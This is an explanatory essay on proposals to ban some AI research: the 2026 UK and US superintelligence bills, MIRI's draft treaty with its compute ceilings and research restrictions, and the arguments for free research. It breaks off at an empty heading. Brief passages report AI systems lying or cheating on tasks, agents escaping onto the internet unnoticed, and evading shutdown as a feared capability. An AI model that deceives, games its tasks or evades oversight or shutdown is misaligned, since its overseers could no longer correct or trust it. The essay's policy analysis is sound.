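# Should Some AI Research Be Off Limits? Prohibition, Open Research and the Public's Part in the Choice

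## What it means to put research off limits

The debate over forbidden AI research is about whether governments should outlaw some lines of research for everyone, whatever they intend to do with the results. Most technology law lets engineers experiment, then regulates what companies sell or how buyers use it. A research ban would apply before there is anything to sell. Its supporters think that, for some kinds of AI, regulating the finished product would be too late.

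In September 2026, legislators in two countries proposed bans of this sort on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit developing, deploying and operating such systems. Within days, more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament had asked the prime minister to back it, but the government refused, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual members very rarely become law without government support, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

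In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed on 23 September with a broader bill. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and compares it with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has those traits.

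Some people would let an AI safety body, a public institution set up to test advanced AI, study its risks or regulate it, decide which research is off limits. The best-known example, the UK's AI Safety Institute, began with no regulatory powers and no responsibility for release decisions, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

### Dual-use research

The argument is about dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, since hardly anyone defends research meant to hurt people. The standard definition comes from biology. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to research conducted for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose results could be intentionally misused to endanger health or the environment. This excludes designing a nerve agent for an army,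 but includes developing software to search for medicines if the same software can search for poisons. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which inverting a model built to find therapeutic compounds produced lethal ones.

Taken broadly, the definition covers a great deal of science. The WHO framework therefore uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could use to cause harm with little or no modification. This term would cover a tested protocol for making a virus spread faster, but not a microbiology textbook.

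The word "dual-use" also has an older, different meaning. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and people who work on arms and export control still apply it to technology with both civilian and military uses. In this sense, a navigation chip is dual-use even if every buyer obeys the law.

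The biological definition fits AI awkwardly for two reasons. First, it emphasizes what the researchers intended. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that this leaves out the harm that arises later, as results circulate and other people repurpose them. Second, the WHO definition assumes that harm comes from someone misusing the research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry about misuse too, but their main fear is that a sufficiently capable system will itself act against human interests, which could happen even if everyone involved meant well.

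### Six points at which a rule can apply

The stages of a research project are choosing a question, finding the money, doing the experiment, publishing the method, releasing the data or the model, and putting the system to use (deployment). Governments can restrict any of these stages. Biologists are used to the idea. The WHO framework, for example, gives funders, research institutions and publishers separate duties.

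Suppose a university group finds a way to train a capable AI model with a tenth of the usual computation. In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it produces the right outputs. The computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, so the group could match it with 5 × 10²³. The method would let a hospital train a model it could never afford before, but it would do the same for an organisation that no AI company would accept as a customer.

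A tenfold reduction in computation is large but plausible. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold on its own. They also put average algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, meaning that better methods let the same capability be reached with about a third of the computation each year. The hypothetical discovery would deliver a little over two years of average progress in one step.

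A rule can stop research at the earliest stage by forbidding the question itself. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research into cheaper training of general models does both, so our university group could not lawfully begin. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK by the campaign group ControlAI, would make pursuing a listed scientific objective a crime with a maximum sentence of life. The only objective it requires ministers to list is automated AI research, which means getting AI systems to do AI research largely by themselves. The offence would cover a project to build a machine that discovers cheaper training methods. It probably would not cover our university group, whose members do the thinking themselves,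 unless ministers added their topic to the list or a court found that the group had recklessly risked helping to create superintelligence. Rules about which questions researchers may pursue do little to prevent accidental discoveries. A team trying to speed up software for reading X-rays could notice halfway through that its method works on AI models of every kind.

Funding rules are gentler, and the United States already has a strict one in biology. In July, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as by making a virus spread more easily. Under the same policy, officials will monitor biological research that uses AI but will not cut off its funding, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life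 sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If a government refused grants for cheaper training methods, a university group that depends on grants would have to drop the project, while a company paying for the same work out of its own revenue would continue.

Computation is the natural thing to limit at the experiment stage. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be controlled research, allowed only with approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The group could try its idea at 10²¹ FLOP without telling anyone. But to show that it can match gpt-oss-120B, it needs the run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and in this range inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, so a brand-new method would fail. If the law limited computation but had no list of approved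 methods, the run would need approval like any other in that range. Once the method got out, anyone training just below the 10²⁴ ceiling could make a model that used to take about ten times as much computation, nearly 10²⁵ FLOP. This is why the draft pairs its limits on computation with limits on research.

If the law forbids only publication, a research group can keep its paper and code private, but its members still know how to do the work and will take that knowledge to their next jobs. Another laboratory may also find the same thing next year. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that secrecy about algorithms and data will delay forbidden projects at first, without giving lasting assurance that they have stopped. In biology, many journal editors screen manuscripts for possible misuse, but they do so voluntarily and unevenly, and no international standard exists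 for weighing the risks against the benefits, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026). AI papers may not pass through an editor at all before release, since researchers commonly post them online themselves.

A rule on releasing the model has different effects from a rule on publishing the paper. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. Open weights are weights released for anyone to download, run and modify. If the group may publish its method but not its weights, companies with enough chips can follow the method, but the student and the small criminal gang get nothing they can run. If it may release the weights but must keep the method secret, everyone gets this model without learning how to make the next one cheaply. Similar choices arise over training data.

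Managed access is a middle course that gives the result only to vetted users, under conditions. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which researchers reach a sensitive system only through a monitored online service, with identity checks and audits, and lose access at the first sign of dangerous intent. Developers cannot revoke access this way once people have downloaded a system's weights.

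Finally, a government can regulate only deployment. The group can choose its question, accept its grant, run its experiment and release everything, and the law applies once a firm builds a medical adviser on the result. The European Union's AI Act leans this way, with an exemption for systems made solely for scientific research. A government that takes this approach must still decide at what point the rules apply to a system. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaigning nonprofit published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys a system that could, for example, enable cyberattacks, and would ban the most dangerous systems.

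### Where research ends and the product begins

In many sciences, the six points really do come one after another. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a promising new drug molecule may still need a decade of clinical testing. Regulators therefore have plenty of time to act before the drug reaches pharmacies.

In AI, the interval between research and product can vanish. A university group can only prove that its method produces a capable model by producing one. When the experiment ends, the university's computers hold a model that can write code and answer questions for anyone with the password, though it might need polish before anyone would pay for it. Lawmakers who want to regulate products but leave research free have to decide whether such a model counts as research or as a product.

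Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before training, because once a model is trained a government would also have to police how it is run, which they expect to take more invasive measures. ControlAI's draft prohibition would have courts confiscate research records, along with the weights, training data and source code, after a conviction for developing or deploying superintelligence.

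Companies also blur the line between research and deployment by using their models before releasing them. A developer can have a new model write software or plan experiments in-house before the public has heard of it. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. This use is deployment, because the system is doing real work, and it is also research, because part of that work may be designing the next model. Carried far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

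In the invented example, the tenfold saving might then come from a company's unreleased model, with no university group involved. A ban enforced by tracking human researchers would miss it. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, automating forbidden research would, under most plausible regimes, take only unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable enough AI. One remedy the paper suggests is an agreement that would regulate a product solely to control research, by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model is poor at AI research.

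Small differences in the bills' wording therefore matter a good deal. The Sanders–Casar bill requires approval before *public* deployment, which does not by itself cover a model used inside the company that made it. To cover internal use, the bill has to rely on its other provisions, including federal monitoring at every stage of a system's life. Sobel's bill lists operation separately from development and deployment, and the Future of Life Institute's proposal covers use as well as deployment.

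### Three positions

Supporters of prohibition want a law or an international agreement to ban certain kinds of AI research for everyone. Supporters of free research would let people study what they like and apply the law to what they release and how others use it. Others would allow risky work under review, monitoring or managed access. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar approach, with controls aimed mainly at dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science.

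## The case for prohibiting some AI research

The most detailed case for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian nonprofit where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that bans are seldom the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But they want to prevent superintelligence, and they would restrict research because they think a ban on superintelligence alone would fail.

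### Stopping a system before it exists

Engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. Training sets the model's weights, and nobody can then adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Existing models sometimes lie to users or cheat on their tasks, although developers try to prevent it. When a chatbot cheats, its developer can try again to fix it, but Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest faults in a superintelligence may appear only once the system is too capable for anyone to correct.

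The likelihood of a catastrophe remains a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nobody can check such figures against past cases, as a regulator can with aircraft. Scher and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than these respondents consider an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the true figure is close to zero has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

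*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why MIRI thinks it would be too late for a government to wait until a dangerous model appears and then order its owner to delete it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also puts copies on many different chips and saves more as it proceeds. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to a rival government that a company has deleted a model.

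The difficulty of proof matters most between countries that distrust each other. Within one country, a court could punish anyone caught keeping a copy, which would deter many companies. But a single hidden copy could defeat the purpose of the order. If the model could do AI research, its owner could use it to find better methods without another large training run.

Waiting also requires knowing when to stop. Barnett points out that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do once trained, or reliably measure whether it could set off a dangerous round of further development. Governments might learn where the limit was only after a company had crossed it.

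### Why a limit on computation leaks

Scher and colleagues would therefore stop dangerous models at the training stage, with the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling described earlier. A ceiling on computation is attractive because inspectors can count chips. But a fixed ceiling becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve.

If better methods divide the computation needed for a given capability by *r* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ FLOP at the start. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is a hundred times the ceiling. If *r* = 3, the historical average that Scher and colleagues use, a lawful run could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over four years.

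Progress may well be faster than that. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, counting every stage of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At 10-fold, the gap closes in two years, since 10²⁴ × 10² = 10²⁶. To keep the ceiling as strict as on the first day, governments would have to lower it to 10²³ FLOP after one year and, after two, to 10²², the level below which the draft agreement requires no approval.

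The hardware limits become less effective in the same way. The agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If training needs only a tenth as much computation after a year, one or two chips can do what 16 did. Eventually home computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

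The leak could be much slower or faster than Ho's best guess implies. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a response to Ho's article, puts algorithmic progress at only 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. At the other extreme, Scher calculated in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* how quickly cheaper models catch up with earlier ones.

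| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a 10²⁴ FLOP run to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run of today | Time for one chip to do the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 9.8 years | 5.9 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

All these figures are based on little data, because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold a year, but it describes the method as quite unreliable. Ho says his own guess might change from one day to the next.

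Whether a research ban is necessary also depends on where the gains come from, which is disputed. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes may account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow. In one experiment, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress works like this, a limit on computation would also hold back much of the algorithmic progress, and a research ban would add less than MIRI supposes.

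However, those experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP rest on extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Even if the extrapolation is right, it implies progress of about 2.2-fold a year at that scale, which would close the hundredfold gap in under six years. That might be acceptable for a pause of a year or two, but Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, and over that time even the slowest rate in the table would make the ceiling useless.

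Ho suspects that better training data explains a large part of the gains. Companies now spend billions of dollars on filtering, buying and generating data. A ban that covered new algorithms but allowed this work could therefore fail to prevent much of the gains.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for limiting research. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, which would give inspectors no time to adjust the ceiling. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far less computation than today's. People learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

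### What the draft agreement would forbid

Article VIII of the draft agreement lists four categories of restricted research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the computation it needs;
- ways to spread training across many sites so that it can happen outside monitored facilities, or to get around the limits on computation;
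- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Half the list concerns hardware, so the article would affect many engineers who have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues include chip design because a more efficient chip does the same work with less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

The article would let an international office, the Research Controls division, decide whether each restricted activity is controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research. As the technology develops, the division could change which activities fall into each category, or change the definition of restricted research itself.

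Governments that joined could not support prohibited research in any way, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying the chips. The clause is broad because a company in one country could hire a researcher in another to operate chips in a third. If the division classified the work of the university group with the tenfold saving as prohibited, the government could not give the group a grant, and a state university could not teach the method.

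The agreement permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided that it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. People could also keep using existing AI models. The team working on X-ray software could continue as before, but if its method turned out to improve AI models of every kind, it would have to report the discovery through a secure channel rather than simply publish it.

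Scher and colleagues would keep these restrictions until researchers had built a years-long record of solving the relevant safety problems and agreed on methods that work. Some AI companies hope to reach that point sooner by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problems, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. They accept that a long halt would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead, and that no government is ready to sign.

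### The American and British bills

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar has the same aim, but it would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, whereas the draft agreement provides for an end to the restrictions. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, such as by overthrowing the US government.

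The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the safety rules that end the pause on other advanced AI. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Besides the prison sentences for individuals, the bill provides for a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban, including through export controls.

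The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their products. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each said they would halt or delay development if their technology outran their safeguards. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), but the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

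The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, so it would not weaken as training became cheaper. But if Barnett is right that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities, officials may discover that a system is illegal only after a company has trained it, when it may be too late to be sure of deleting every copy. Reviewing developers' plans would help only if reviewers could recognise a dangerous project from those plans. The draft agreement avoids this difficulty by capping computation, but it then has to restrict research that would let developers build dangerous systems under the cap.

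The UK bill also defines superintelligence by what it can do. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. In the published draft, a system counts as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally or recklessly developing such a system would be a crime. People accused of doing so intentionally could not defend themselves on the grounds that they had hoped to benefit people, had followed a voluntary safety code, or had developed it as a side project of other research. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

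ControlAI's draft would also regulate the steps on the way to superintelligence. Ministers would have to monitor large suppliers of computation and set precautions to stop developers from making AI materially better at cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, or developing weapons or other high-risk technology. A court would presume that a developer had taken a substantial risk if its work had led to a material improvement in any of these abilities. That could affect companies with no interest in superintelligence, since a model that gets better at finding security flaws for its owners may also get better at attacking other people's computers.

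Introducing the bill, Alex Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", as Pinsent Masons reported. But a British ban would not stop work at a data centre in Texas. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Supporters of the British bill therefore value it largely as a first diplomatic step. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Ministers rejected the ban but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks, as Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

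### Narrower bans

A legislature unwilling to do all this could forbid only one kind of research. In November, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement and described the ban as a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. One reason to start there is Barnett's warning that limits on human researchers would matter much less once AI could do the research itself. But such a ban would still let people develop better methods themselves and let companies train ever larger models.

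ControlAI's draft shows one way to write such a ban. It makes pursuing automated AI research an offence when an AI system shapes the aims or methods of the work and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore let AI write its code and run its experiments if its staff approved the plan each time. But as AI takes on more of the work, staff may understand less of what they are approving.

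Another reason for prohibition is that AI systems might themselves suffer. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so they could unknowingly create a system that suffers. Because software is easy to copy, one such system could quickly become millions.

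A ban on research that might create conscious AI would protect AI systems from people, so the case for it would remain even if engineers learned to make superintelligence safe. It would cover only research in which the researchers had reason to think their system might be conscious, which would leave most AI research alone. But the ban would be hard to apply because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Researchers who think that no computer program can be conscious would say they were taking no risk, and nobody could yet prove them wrong.

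### Would a ban give governments too much power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer this objection in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaties they want would also forbid governments from building superintelligence. Because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips, they expect a ban to intrude on ordinary people no more than controls on nuclear technology do.

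Scher and colleagues are more worried about abuse. They admit that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. They think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit the danger from governments, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

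The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is convincing for large data centres, which few people own and inspectors can visit without entering anyone's home. It is less convincing for research, which happens in ordinary universities and companies. A government that enforced Article VIII would have to watch what some scientists study, teach and publish. The comparison with nuclear controls also depends on the research ban working. If methods keep improving, governments will have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or let the ceiling fail. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI development on a laptop might be possible in ten years if research continues.

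The draft agreement is meant to bind governments as well as companies, but this is hardest to enforce at the most secretive sites. It would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, including military data centres. That concession makes the major powers more likely to join, but a government that wanted to build superintelligence in secret would probably choose such a site.

ControlAI's draft suggests what the powers might look like in a democracy. A minister who reasonably believed that an AI system was approaching a dangerous level of skill could order its owner to stop work for up to six months, even if the owner had broken no law. The minister could renew the order repeatedly without a vote in Parliament, after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament a written explanation. The draft requires the minister to consider whether a milder measure would be enough, and it bars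 inspectors from private homes. But it provides no appeal to a tribunal, so a company that thought the minister was wrong would have to go to court under general public law while the order remained in force.

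## The case for free research and regulated deployment

People who would leave research free still want laws on what AI companies sell and what buyers do with it. They would mostly leave enforcement to the bodies that already oversee cars, medicines and banks. On 1 and 2 September 2026, all 20 G20 members endorsed similar principles, which advise governments against creating new regulators for AI, the news site Forkast reported. Sanders and Casar announced their ban the next day.

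Supporters of free research tend to offer several arguments at once. These are worth assessing separately, because evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Harm comes from use

In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2018) proposed "that we avoid regulating AI research, but move to regulate AI applications". He argued this partly because the boundary between AI and other software keeps moving, whereas officials can recognise a car or a medical device and already have rules for both. If a driverless car crashes, the law can hold its owner responsible, and the manufacturer too if a defect contributed.

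Etzioni suggested five rules for existing agencies to apply. Nobody should turn AI into a weapon, and owners and makers should be held responsible for what their AI does. An AI system should disclose that it is not human, keep confidential information private, and not worsen existing bias. The weapons rule goes further than the others because Etzioni wrote that "we should not create AI-enabled killing machines", which restricts building them as well as using them.

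A reply in the same magazine, O'Sullivan and Thierer's (2018) *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, asked for even less regulation. It defended "permissionless innovation", under which companies may launch a product without asking first and the law acts afterwards if the product does harm. They argued that people notice the victims of a new technology but not the people who die while waiting for it. In one model they cite, regulation that delayed driverless cars by 5% would lead to 15,500 deaths, and a 25% delay would lead to 112,400. Yet they too thought that "killer robots" and other existential threats might need control.

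Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, drew the same line between technology and applications in his 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compared an AI model to an electric motor. Regulators can list what might go wrong with a blender or an electric car, but they cannot usefully do so for motors in general. Ng therefore objected to rules that judge a model by the computation that went into it, which he likened to regulating motors by horsepower. Either a 2-horsepower motor or a 100-horsepower one can end up in a dangerous medical device. On this view, a model that engineers are testing in a company's data centre is still technology, and it becomes an application when someone builds it into software for a particular purpose.

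The motor analogy fits cases in which a person misuses a tool, but it fits less well when a company sells the motor itself, as AI companies do with general assistants. This is because one assistant can give medical advice, write software and draft contracts, and no single regulator covers all these uses. Ng's answer was to demand more of companies as their audience grows, so that a service with 100 million users faces stricter rules than a trial with 100. But audience size is a poor guide to some dangers, since one user with a good enough hacking tool may do more damage than millions of people asking for recipes.

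Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP that he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, he returned to the subject in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He accepts there that governments should regulate AI products that endanger the public, as they do drugs and aircraft, but sees no point in regulating research. He adds that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research. If so, a principle of free research would leave some of the largest AI companies' work open to regulation.

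### Nobody can predict what research will yield

This argument is older than modern AI. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. Each watches what the others have fitted and looks for the next piece, and Polanyi argued that a central director would only slow them down. He recalled that when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio in January 1945 what practical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, neither could think of any. The first atomic bombs exploded within months. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can steer science towards useful results, but it also supports the case for restricting research, because the use he and Russell missed was a weapon.

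Lawmakers are no better at prediction. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) points out that the European Union's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, was more than 100 pages long but never used the words "large language model" or "generative". Officials at the time worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance. A list of forbidden research topics written that year would probably have reflected the same worries.

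Early rules can also push a technology down the wrong path. In the 1950s, American engineers were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor. By 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Bryan and Teodoridis therefore prefer to make companies pay for harm after it happens. They would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

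MIRI starts from the same uncertainty but concludes that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. The underlying disagreement is about whether people could recover from a mistake. A country can replace a bad reactor design at great expense, but supporters of a ban think nobody could recall a superintelligence.

Bryan and Teodoridis mention one strategy for irreversible harms, from theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. If AI that proves harmful in one industry is likely to be harmful in others, a government might keep it out of high-risk places, such as nuclear plants, until safer industries have tried it. This would restrict adoption but leave research free. The strategy would work only if the early failures were small enough to learn from.

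### Open criticism finds errors

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be right, or partly right, and that even a false one forces people to remember why they reject it. He also gave an example that resembles the modern distinction between research and use. People may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish them for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

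Mill added that nobody thinks actions should be as free as opinions. A training run that occupies thousands of chips is an action. Mill's argument therefore supports the freedom to publish the university group's paper on cheaper training more strongly than the freedom to run the experiment, whatever protection a constitution might give.

A recent case shows how much outside critics depend on published information to check a company's claims. Google had announced that a team of AI agents built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In May 2026, a team that included the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined this claim in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They found from Google's own account that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, and that the agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run. But Google had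 not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had written the system or copied one from the internet.

No law made Google withhold these things. A ban on publication would make such secrecy compulsory, and officials would have to trust more of what companies told them. But the critics needed the logs and the code, which Google could have shown to a few independent evaluators without publishing anything. The case supports outside scrutiny more clearly than it supports a right to publish everything.

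### Who would hold the knowledge

LeCun thinks control of AI by a few companies is more dangerous than AI itself. He accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of using talk of safety to win rules in their own favour, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that they "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. Ng told the senators that large companies wanted licences and reporting duties that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, hindering free software in particular. He was still making this argument in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026).

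Licences and paperwork do favour companies with large legal departments, but under the universal ban in MIRI's draft agreement, the leading companies would lose their main line of research along with everyone else. LeCun also had a stake in the debate, since his employer, Meta, was giving away its models' weights and rules against doing so would have hurt the company.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about governments. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, officials would have to restrict open weights, then online access to models, and might soon control what research people could share. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

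MIRI's draft agreement leaves small experiments unrestricted, but it allows the definition of restricted research to be changed later, so the restrictions could expand in the way Kapoor and Narayanan fear. Scher and colleagues are more afraid of a company controlling a superintelligence.

### Safety research needs freedom too

LeCun objected that a pause would reduce the knowledge people need to make AI safer. He asked how anyone could design seat belts before the car existed. This argument was more persuasive in 2023, when both he and Ng expected human-level AI to take decades. By September 2026, OpenAI's president was saying that the company's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

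Ng gave a better example in OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, which continued whatever text it received. The company trained later versions to follow instructions, which made them less likely to produce abusive text and also much more useful. The same training improved both safety and capability, so a regulator could hardly have permitted one improvement without the other. MIRI's draft agreement might well have restricted that training.

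A cap on model size could cause a similar problem. Bryan and Teodoridis report growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to keep in line with their users' intentions. If that is right, a law against large models, meant to give researchers time to find a solution, could prevent them from finding it. MIRI answers that a model powerful enough to help may be too dangerous to trust.

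The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used this argument against the Sanders–Casar bill. ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, wrote in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that safety research and testing should "proceed alongside the development of increasingly capable AI". He also warned that China would not stop because the United States did, so a ban would give up the American lead without removing the danger. Scher and colleagues share his worry about stopping alone. Castro does not discuss the bill's commitment to seek a worldwide ban there.

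### How likely is a catastrophe?

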